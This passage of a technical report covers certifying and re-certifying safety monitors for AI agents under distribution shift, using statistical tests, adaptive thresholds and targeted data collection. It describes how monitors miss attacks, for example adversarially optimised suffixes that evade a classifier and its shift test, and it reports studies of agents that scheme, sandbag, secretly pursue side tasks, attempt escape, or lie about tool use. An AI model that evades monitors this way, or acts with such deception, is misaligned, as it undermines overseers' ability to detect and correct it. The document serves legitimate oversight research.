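Such a wealth process has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever reaching *c* times its starting value (Ville's inequality, 1939). An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however often the developers check it. Suppose the wealth is 1 when a shift begins, the test bets on small p-values (*ε* = −1), and the shift makes every p-value 0.2. The wealth then grows by 30% per case and passes 100 after 18 cases.

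The guarantee can make detection somewhat slower. Leong gave a related betting test and the KS test the same 500 reference scores and ran both on the same streams. The betting test took 35.7 prompts on average to raise an alarm, compared with 27.5 for the KS test.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

A test that reacts to any change will also react to harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data cover well and whose risk is easy to predict, the test doesn't need to raise an alarm.

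Their method, WATCH, therefore estimates the density ratio between new and old patients and uses it to weight the old cases when it computes each p-value, as weighted conformal prediction does. Wealth should then grow only if the estimated ratio is wrong or the correct answers have changed. A second, unweighted test looks at the inputs alone, and the two results together suggest a cause:

- If only the input test reacts, the shift is probably mild enough for reweighting to handle, as with the young adults.
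- If both react, the inputs have probably moved too far from the data, for example because the new patients are much older.
- If only the weighted test reacts, the correct answers have probably changed, for example because a new microbe is especially dangerous to children.

The weighted test needs the correct answer for every case. On three datasets where the researchers changed the correct answers, it raised an alarm after 116 to 190 cases on average. A test that tracks errors directly took 537 to 803 cases with the same 1% limit on false alarms. That slower test, from Podkopaev and Ramdas's *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), checks whether the error rate has risen by more than a chosen amount, which is closer to what a safety certificate is about.

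Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, bet directly on misses. Let *b* be the certified limit on the miss rate, *λ* the stake, and *M<sub>t</sub>* equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The wealth follows

$$E_t=E_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda\,(M_t-b)\big)$$

Suppose a monitor's certificate allows a miss rate of 5% and the stake is 5. Each miss multiplies the wealth by 5.75, and each harmful transcript the monitor catches multiplies it by 0.75. At a true miss rate of 5%, the expected wealth stays constant, so if the alarm is set to go off when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the alarm goes off after about 30 labelled harmful transcripts on average.

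Dubey and Huo's test can keep running when the operator replaces the model, as long as each new model gets its own certificate from fresh calibration data. In one experiment with a target miss rate of 10%, the miss rate for a weaker replacement model was 9.9% with fresh calibration and 16.4% with the old model's calibration. In replays of a question-answering service, the test raised an alarm on all 210 sequences with a harmful shift and on none of the 222 others. The test can use only those questions for which someone later supplies the correct answer.

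Some methods replace these labels with estimates. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) raises an alarm when a second model's estimates of the first model's errors rise significantly. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) trains probes on a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate whether each verdict agrees with the deployer's policy. In its experiment, prompts from a harm category that the probes had not seen rose from zero to 30% of traffic over 19,000 cases. The probe-based method raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. A KS test on the classifier's scores also did so in all 100, typically at 13.4%. But the probe-based method had 14 false alarms in 90 unchanged streams and the KS test had none, so it is unclear whether the probes are an improvement. The probes' error estimates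 also come from old data and may fail under the same new conditions as the classifier.

### Thresholds that adapt to observed errors

Instead of raising an alarm, a monitor can adjust its threshold after each mistake. Gibbs and Candès introduced this approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). For a safety monitor with a target miss rate *α*, the threshold at time *t* is the score below which a share *α<sub>t</sub>* of the harmful calibration transcripts fall. After each harmful transcript, the level changes by

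$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t)$$

where *e<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is a step size. A miss lowers the level, so the monitor flags more.

If the level drops below zero, the monitor flags everything and can't miss, so the level rises again. It can therefore never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up all the updates then limits how far the average error can be from the target. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, restate the result for *T* cases:

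$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

This bound holds for any sequence of data, but it concerns only the long-run average. With a target and starting level of 2% and a step size of 0.01, the right side is 99/*T*, so the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after 9,900 harmful transcripts. A step size of 0.1 reduces that to 1,080, but a single miss then moves the level from 0.02 to −0.078, and the monitor flags every transcript, including harmless ones, until at least 39 more harmful transcripts have arrived. The method also requires data on misses, so people would have to review transcripts that the monitor did not flag.

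| Method | Labels needed from deployment | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| KS test on scores | None | None in general; developers measure its false alarm rate on past streams |
| MMD on embeddings | None | Limits false alarms for a single check |
| Conformal martingale on scores or inputs | None | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, if cases are exchangeable |
| Weighted conformal martingale | Every case it tests | The same, if only the inputs changed and the density ratio is right |
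| Betting on misses | Every case it bets on | The same, if the miss rate stays within its certified limit |
| Adaptive threshold | Every case it learns from | Brings the long-run average error close to the target for any data |

None of these guarantees says how quickly a test will detect a harmful shift, or that it will detect one at all.

### Shift tests on four safety classifiers

Leong tried the KS test on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, and ShieldGemma has 9 billion. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections. A run counted as a detection only if the test raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change.

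The test met this standard in 86.8% of 800 runs. With a window of 100 scores, its average delay was 39.7 prompts. It alarmed in every shifted stream, so the other 13.2% of runs failed only because it alarmed before the change or on the unchanged stream. The table shows the average delay in prompts for four of the collections. In the fifth, the software cut off long texts, which removed the harmful part of most prompts.

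| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Public jailbreaks | Prompts with adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 |

The prompts in these streams changed in harmfulness as well as wording. The first 500 were all harmless and the rest were mostly harmful, so even a classifier that still worked perfectly would have given the later prompts higher scores and triggered the alarm. The 86.8% figure therefore shows that the test detects changes in scores, but not that it detects a loss of accuracy.

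The test can also give no warning when the classifier fails. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that an algorithm had optimized until DeBERTa rated the prompts safe. Most of their scores looked like those of harmless prompts, and the KS test on DeBERTa missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

The false alarm rate depended heavily on the reference data. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Developers therefore need data that cover normal traffic even to detect departures from it.

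Shifts are harder to detect when they affect only a small share of traffic. In a simulation, the KS test detected a shift 80% of the time only once shifted prompts made up 20% of traffic. A cumulative sum test, which adds up small excesses over time, reached the same detection rate at 4% of traffic, though it took about 930 prompts. Its false alarm rate on mixed traffic is uncertain, because it was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another.

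### Why the estimated density ratios collapsed

Leong also tested whether weighted conformal prediction could restore 90% validity after a shift. This method requires the density ratio between deployment and calibration data, which Leong estimated by training a logistic regression to tell their embeddings apart. If the two samples are the same size, a case with a predicted 80% probability of coming from deployment and 20% of coming from calibration has an estimated ratio of 4.

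For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the regression separated the calibration and deployment samples perfectly. Their embeddings contain 768 to 4,096 numbers, but there were only 300 calibration cases and 200 deployment cases. A regression with more coefficients than examples can usually separate any two groups, even random ones. The regression therefore gave every calibration case a ratio near zero, which the software raised to a preset minimum of 0.1. Weighting all cases equally has the same effect as not weighting them, so the method left the threshold almost unchanged.

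The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, so it did not reveal the problem. It is equally misleading when a calibration set has no long transcripts.

To check the explanation, Leong randomly split harmless reference prompts into two groups, so there was no shift to detect. On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the regression still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on the prompts it was trained on, but it did little better than chance on new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.53.

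Reducing the number of dimensions with principal component analysis helped. This method replaces each embedding with a few weighted sums of its numbers, chosen to preserve as much of the variation as possible. With 32 sums, the regression could no longer separate the samples perfectly, and validity on the public jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 sums, validity collapsed again for both models.

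These improvements do not provide a guarantee. The calibration cases were all harmless and the deployment cases all harmful, so the data lacked the overlap that the theory requires. Llama Guard's effective sample size after the reduction was only about 20. The 32 dimensions kept 82% to 91% of the variation, but the lost part could include a detail that makes a prompt dangerous.

### The minimum abstention rate

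A system whose error rate has risen above its target can still meet the target by withholding some of its answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share it has to withhold. Let *μ* be the error rate over all cases, *α* the target for the answers it releases, and *a* the share it withholds. At best, every withheld answer is wrong, so

$$\mu\le\alpha(1-a)+a\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

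In one of Kotte's examples, a 72-billion-parameter model extracts names from news articles with an error rate of 24%, and the target is 10%. To meet the target, the system must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its answers. Of every 1,000 answers, 240 are wrong, and withholding 156 of those leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, or about 10%. The system can reach this minimum only if its confidence score ranks wrong answers below right ones. If the score ranks them less accurately, the system must also withhold many correct answers.

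Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to graded errors, such as the share of names that a model gets wrong. Kotte used it to set a confidence threshold on one dataset and then applied that threshold to another, in 16 combinations of datasets and models. The target error rate was 10%, but the error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and so did an adaptive threshold with each of seven step sizes. The few runs that met the target withheld nearly everything.

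Part of the adaptive method's problem is that it counts a withheld answer as having no error. If it releases 20 of 100 answers and 10 of those 20 are wrong, it records an error rate of 10%, although half of the released answers are wrong. The formula printed in the paper also lowers the confidence threshold after an error, which would release more answers. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their results are weak evidence about adaptive thresholds in general. The minimum abstention rate does not depend on this formula.

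Kotte also tested a monitor with full feedback, which receives the correct answer even for cases where it withholds its own, and releases answers only when a betting test certifies that their error rate meets the target. It certified none of the 16 transfers, so it released no answers and never violated the target. On easier data, where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of answers. The guarantee requires full feedback, because feedback on released answers alone can't show whether the next release will be right after a shift. Kotte proves that any system limited to such feedback can be made to violate its target if it ever releases answers.

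### Limits of out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detectors check each input separately for signs that it came from a different source than the training data. Many of them use the uncertainty or the internal features of a classifier trained for another task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this can't work reliably, because a classifier learns only the features that distinguish its own classes. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the network's features reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. Using uncertainty doesn't solve this, since a classifier can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar picture and low confidence to a familiar but ambiguous one.

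Some limits apply to detectors of any design. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that if familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, an algorithm trained only on familiar data generally can't approach the best possible detector for whatever unfamiliar data turn up. For example, if both kinds of data include short backup sessions, whether a detector should flag them depends on how common they are in each, and the training data cover only the familiar kind. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible even without overlap, and conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere. They find that it is possible under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows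 that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of successful learning.

Even a detector that caught every departure from past data would not identify wrong verdicts. Lin and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced motions very unlike those in training, but the controller still kept the pole upright. Conversely, when a company bans a practice it used to allow, such as copying log files to an outside server, some of the monitor's verdicts become wrong, but the transcripts and scores stay the same, so no test of them would raise an alarm.

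### Changes inside a hosted model

The monitor itself can also change. Developers who rent a language model from a provider may not know when the provider replaces or compresses it, and a threshold set for the old version may not suit the new one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect such changes from the model's outputs alone. The method regularly sends the model the same set of prompts, samples the answers and measures the distance between old and new answers. A permutation test then shuffles the old and new answers together to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in users' behavior can't cause an alarm.

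Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities that some providers report for each token, and found 37 suspected changes. The researchers could not confirm them. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, though one of the two said it makes changes regularly. For providers that do not report probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between answers, since even a tiny change in the model can shift that balance. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only outputs. An alarm from any of these tests is a reason for developers to rerun their labelled examples, but it does not show that the monitor has become worse.

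### What a system can do after an alarm

An alarm about a single session can trigger an immediate response. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a second model to score an answer's safety while the first model is still writing it. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The system can then stop the answer, have a stronger model check it, or pass it to a person. To limit false alarms, the developers set the threshold much as in split conformal prediction, but with safe answers as calibration data.

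This simple rule performed about as well as more complex sequential tests, and it flagged wrong solutions to math problems roughly halfway through. The model that supplied the scores affected the results more than the choice of test did. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers in a dataset for which its scoring model was specially trained, but fewer than 80% of harmful conversations in another, where it used Llama Guard. Like other conformal guarantees, the limit on false alarms no longer holds once traffic shifts.

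An alarm about overall traffic puts many verdicts in doubt, including some from before the alarm. If the alarm takes about 40 prompts to go off, developers should recheck what the monitor let through in that time. Until they know more, they can send unfamiliar sessions to reviewers, though even 5% of 10,000 daily sessions is 500 transcripts a day. They can also return the deployment to conditions that the data support, for instance by limiting session length or withdrawing the agent's permission to send files.

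Repairing the monitor takes new labels. In their experiments, Sandoval and Topcu audited 300 newly labelled cases after each alarm and used them to update the probes. They accepted an update if, on another 300 cases, the share of harmful cases caught and the false alarm rate were both within five percentage points of their values before the shift. This repaired the monitor within four audits in 79 of 100 episodes, typically using 600 labels in total. In the other 21, the classifier itself needed retraining. The updated probes caught more harmful cases than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs, which suggests that many of the alarms were for shifts that had done little damage.

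Sandoval and Topcu also introduced several harm categories one after another, adding each to the reference data after a successful repair. In two of five sequences, the next category never raised an alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no labels to show whether the classifier was missing the new harm.

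## Collecting data for the missing regimes

Developers who label new cases only after an alarm learn nothing about harms that raise no alarm. They can instead work out which conditions their record lacks and collect data under those conditions. For linear systems, control engineers call this task input design.

### Choosing the next input

While the tank is at rest, every minute adds the same pair of numbers to the record, a temperature of 2 and a dial setting of 1. The record has no variation in the direction perpendicular to that pair. If the engineers set the dial to *u* for the next minute, the variation they add in that direction is

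$$\frac{(2-2u)^2}{5}=0.8\,(u-1)^2$$

Leaving the dial at 1 adds nothing, setting it to 2 adds 0.8, and setting it to 3 adds 3.2. The engineers learn most by moving the dial as far as is safe for the tank.

When a model has many unknown parameters, engineers often try to reduce the sum of the variances of the parameter estimates. *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* (Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2022) adds this sum to the objective that a controller minimizes during an experiment. The controller then chooses inputs that target the largest uncertainties while keeping the state within its limits.

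A controller that keeps replacing old data with new can lose this variation again, because good control holds the input nearly constant. Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2025), in *Persistently Exciting Data-Driven Model Predictive Control*, prevent this with two linear constraints. If the recent inputs are persistently exciting, the next inputs that would destroy this property either don't exist or lie on a hyperplane *a*<sup>⊤</sup>*u* + *c* = 0. The controller has to stay at least a distance *ε* from it, on one side or the other:

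$$a^\top u+c\ge\varepsilon\|a\|\qquad\text{or}\qquad a^\top u+c\le-\varepsilon\|a\|$$

It solves one standard optimization problem for each side and applies the cheaper solution.

Suppose the tank's controller keeps only the last three dial settings, which are 2, 1 and 1, and needs excitation of order 2. The next window is 1, 1, *u*, and its Hankel matrix has determinant *u* − 1. The only setting the controller cannot choose is 1, which would hold the tank at 2 degrees. With *ε* = 0.1, it must choose a setting of at most 0.9 or at least 1.1.

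Heinze Faro and colleagues simulated four connected tanks whose dynamics slowly drifted. A controller that relied on its original data let the output drift away from the target. The self-exciting controller prevented this but caused a small, permanent oscillation.

### Targeted and random exploration

Varied data are not always the most useful. In *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) simulated a car's cruise control and a quadrotor, each with a known barrier function but partly or wholly unknown dynamics. When their controller can't certify any input as safe, it applies the input that might raise the barrier function fastest, given its learned model and that model's uncertainty. It then updates the model and tries again. The controller could certify inputs again after about six seconds for the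 car and two for the quadrotor.

In 100 simulations with different starting states, this targeted method failed less often on both systems than random inputs, which are persistently exciting, and collected less data on average. Neither method can avoid every failure when measurements arrive too slowly. Random inputs provide information about every direction, but the controller only needs to find an input that leads away from danger.

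For a monitor, a random input corresponds to another transcript from the usual source. A developer who wants to certify a monitor for long sessions learns more from the transcripts most likely to refute the claim. Sources of such transcripts differ in which conditions they can cover and how closely they resemble real use.

### Expert-written and synthetic cases

Experts can write cases for any regime they can describe, including attacks that have never happened, but they usually write difficult or blatant ones. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.6 that error rates on its deliberately difficult test cases do not represent average traffic. Such cases can reveal a monitor's weakness but cannot show how often it matters.

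Probes have an additional problem, because a model's activations may depend on whether it chose an action or somebody else wrote it. *Testing few shot coup probes* discusses probes that detect a model's attempts to escape or take over. Developers would probably stop using a model that had made many such attempts, so they have to force it to produce malicious text for training. According to the post, probes trained on forced examples will probably work less well because of the difference in activations, but perhaps well enough to catch the first real attempts, which developers could then use to improve the training data.

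Language models can write far more cases than experts can. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, generated 2,000 transcripts, half of which showed an agent deceiving people while pursuing a goal of its own. They used these transcripts to choose prompts for monitors, then tested the monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents executed real code. The monitors detected much of the misconduct in these runs. Testing a modest number of prompts worked as well as heavy automated optimization, and further optimization only overfitted the monitors to the synthetic data.

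These transcripts would fill little of the gap for the coding agent's developers. The median length was about 4,500 tokens with one generator and 21,800 with the other, both well short of 50,000. The test runs also excluded the 49% of assigned attacks that did not succeed, so the results don't show how well the monitors detect failed attempts.

Filtering can create another gap. If a model discards every harmful example it fails to recognize, the remaining data lack the cases that a similar monitor would miss. Storf and colleagues reduced this risk by telling the filter which attack each transcript was supposed to contain.

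*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of artificial training data. Its 163,016 transcripts are labelled by whether the assistant states something it knows to be false. About three quarters are existing examples with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Probes trained on the full set transferred to long runs in which agents secretly worked on a second task. On one set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance improved with more training data.

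To score an action, the researchers inserted a question about the agent's conduct and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In the longer runs of a second test, general questions caused false alarms, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. To write such a question, a developer has to know roughly what to look for. The researchers had instructed the agents to misbehave, so the experiment shows that the probe transfers to more realistic data, but not whether it transfers to spontaneous misconduct.

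### Models trained to have a known fault

Researchers can also train a fault into a model, creating what they call a model organism. This reaches a regime that instructions can't, in which nothing in the transcript reveals the misconduct. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them had it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The sandbagging probes in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did barely better than chance on model organisms. The two studies used different faults, training data and probe designs, so it is unclear which of these explains the improvement.

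A fault created by narrow training may differ from one that arises naturally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found traces in their activations that reveal what the training was about. Such traces could make a detection method look better than it is.

Damage from the training can have the opposite effect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models trained to follow a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The models' conversation scores were 86% of the original model's, and their scores for natural-looking reasoning were 47%. Retraining them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers repaired much of this damage. The more of its general ability a model regained, the better one tool for reading activations recovered the secret rule.

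Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model organism's knowledge, conversation and naturalness as well as its fault. They also average its weights with the original model's, which weakens the fault somewhat but restores normal behavior.

Sometimes testers can't get trustworthy examples from the model under test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the testers knew of no task on which they could be sure the models were trying their best. The researchers later trained probes on another model's transcripts, but that model was weaker, so even its honest attempts could look like deliberate underperformance.

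### Replaying real conversations on a new model

Real traffic contains situations that experts don't think of and generators don't produce. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses such traffic to test a model before release. The team takes conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts the misbehavior in these replies to forecast misbehavior in deployment. After release, the team repeats the count on real traffic.

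The team finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table shows some of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
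| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming that rates would not change in only 11. They did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of the 11 such categories.

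The team also compared replay with OpenAI's test set of prompts that had previously caused misbehavior, across three releases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by at least that factor, while the test set did so in 7.

To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the production system. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Replay also largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of cases from traditional evaluations.

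Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and online services. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the results of the agent's commands. When the model had no extra information, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. Giving the model access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

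Replay covers only situations that users created with an earlier model. If a new agent can work for twice as long as the earlier one, no old conversation will be as long as its longest sessions. Like any random sample of traffic, replay will also usually miss very rare failures.

### Staged release

An initial release to a small group produces sessions shaped by the new agent's own behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes studying real deployments as necessary for understanding a system's risks. But early users may be employees or enthusiasts whose projects differ from those of later users, and a short trial can miss changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

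A staged release supplies harmless long sessions quickly but harmful ones very slowly. If one in 10,000 of the coding agent's sessions is harmful, as before, and 5% of those are long, collecting 60 harmful long sessions would take 12 million sessions, or more than three years at 10,000 a day.

### Regimes too dangerous to enter

Some data would be unacceptable to collect even if they were easy to get. Testing for a dangerous capability may mean asking a model to do part of the work of developing a weapon. Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an evaluation can harm organizations that neither built nor tested the model, and that testers sometimes relax safeguards to observe the behavior the safeguards suppress. Lu proposes protections that include several layers of containment, different kinds of supervisors and a coordinated way to shut everything down. Capone and colleagues' method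 also risks harm during data collection, because it puts exploration ahead of safety whenever it can't certify an input. With a quadrotor, this could lead to a crash, which is harmless only in simulation.

Simulation is the safest substitute for real data, but its results may not carry over to real conditions. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, reports that guarantees from virtual tests often fail outside the laboratory. Simulated software tools look more promising, but even if a judge mistakes simulated sessions for real ones half the time, the agent may still behave differently in them.

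Scaled-down trials use the real tools but lower the stakes. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that test environments can become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous. Testers can set goals that are unlikely to cause serious harm, or put agents where harm is difficult to cause. For example, they could plant a worthless password in a sealed copy of a company's network. Leaking it takes the same steps as leaking a real one. However, the agent might act differently, or hide its actions better, if it believed the password mattered.

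An assumption about how harm appears in long sessions can replace some of the data. The developers could have the monitor examine each long session in overlapping pieces of 50,000 tokens. If every harmful session contains a piece that resembles a short harmful transcript, the existing test applies to long sessions too. Like the rolling-window probe, this approach can fail if an agent spreads the harm thinly across the session. Checking more pieces also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each piece has a 1% false-alarm rate, 20 independent pieces have an 18% chance of producing at least one.

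For the coding agent, scaled-down trials are probably the best main source of data, because they use real tools and can test the assumption about pieces directly. If even a scaled-down trial of a regime is too dangerous, blocking the agent from that regime is safer than certifying it on simulations alone.

### A plan for the long transcripts

Suppose the developers stop every session at 500,000 tokens, so the missing regime is sessions of 50,000 to 500,000 tokens. They run the agent on large projects in a sealed copy of the company's systems. In some runs, they instruct it to cause a specific harm, then remove that instruction from the transcript before passing it to the monitor. Padding short sessions with harmless text would take less work but be less realistic.

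The harmful sessions should vary in length, in where the harm occurs, and in whether it takes one command or is spread over several files. Harmless sessions should come from the same projects and sealed environment. Otherwise, a monitor could do well by recognizing the environment.

If the monitor catches every long harmful session in the test, the developers need 59 of them (about 60 by the rule of three) to claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of such sessions. With one miss they need 93, and with two they need 124. They should fix the number in advance, because extending the test after a miss weakens the guarantee. If long sessions make up 5% of harmful sessions in deployment and the monitor misses exactly 2% of short ones, limiting the miss rate on long ones to 5% lowers the upper limit on the overall miss rate from 6.9% to 2.15%.

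The 59 sessions have to be independent, and they support a claim only about the mixture the developers tested. The developers would need 59 sessions in each of four groups, or 236 in total, to set separate 5% limits for single-command and multi-file harm, each above and below 200,000 tokens. If they use any of these sessions to improve the monitor, they need new ones for the test.

A staged release can supply the harmless sessions. If the monitor raises no false alarms on 299 independent long ones, its false alarm rate on long sessions is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. A trial with 1,000 sessions a day, 5% of them long, would produce 299 long sessions in about six days.

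The certificate must also state the assumption that the staged harm is at least as hard to detect as real harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related caution about its own tests, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Any harmful long session discovered in deployment is valuable because it directly tests the assumption about staged harm.

### When to reopen the certificate

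Schlor and colleagues' controller keeps its model of the system fixed until a statistical test finds that recent data contradict it, then runs an experiment and updates the model. They compared this approach with constant updates and no updates in a simulation of a motor whose load changed twice. Outside the experiments, the average squared error was 0.0011 with triggered updates, 0.0033 with constant updates and 0.0066 with none. But over the whole simulation, the error was lower with constant updates (0.0032) than with triggered ones (0.0044), because the triggered method kept using the outdated model during its experiments.

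Developers can avoid that weakness by suspending the part of the certificate that is in doubt while they retest. For example, they could again stop sessions at 50,000 tokens until the new results arrive. They can use the shift tests as triggers, but they make many of the important changes themselves and know about them in advance.

| Change | What to do before relying on the certificate again |
|---|---|
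| New version of the agent's model | Run new long sessions, both harmful and harmless |
| New version of the monitor only | Run it on stored labelled sessions that its developers did not use for tuning |
| New tools or permissions | Stage harmful sessions that use them |
| Session limit above 500,000 tokens | Test the new lengths before raising the limit |
| Revised security policy | Relabel the stored sessions under the new rule |
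| A larger share of long sessions of the same kind | Recalculate the overall miss rate |
| A shift alarm or a newly discovered miss | Review recent sessions and retest the affected kind |

Recalculating the upper limit on the overall miss rate for a new mix of sessions requires no new transcripts. If long sessions go from 5% to 20% of harmful sessions, the limit rises from 2.15% to 2.6%.

Users can change the traffic even if the developers do nothing. Williams and colleagues list world events, seasonal habits and new third-party tools among the changes that can make their forecasts wrong. Developers can also compare each forecast with the rate they observe after release. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of that rate, so a larger error would be a reason to check whether the test environment still matches the production system.
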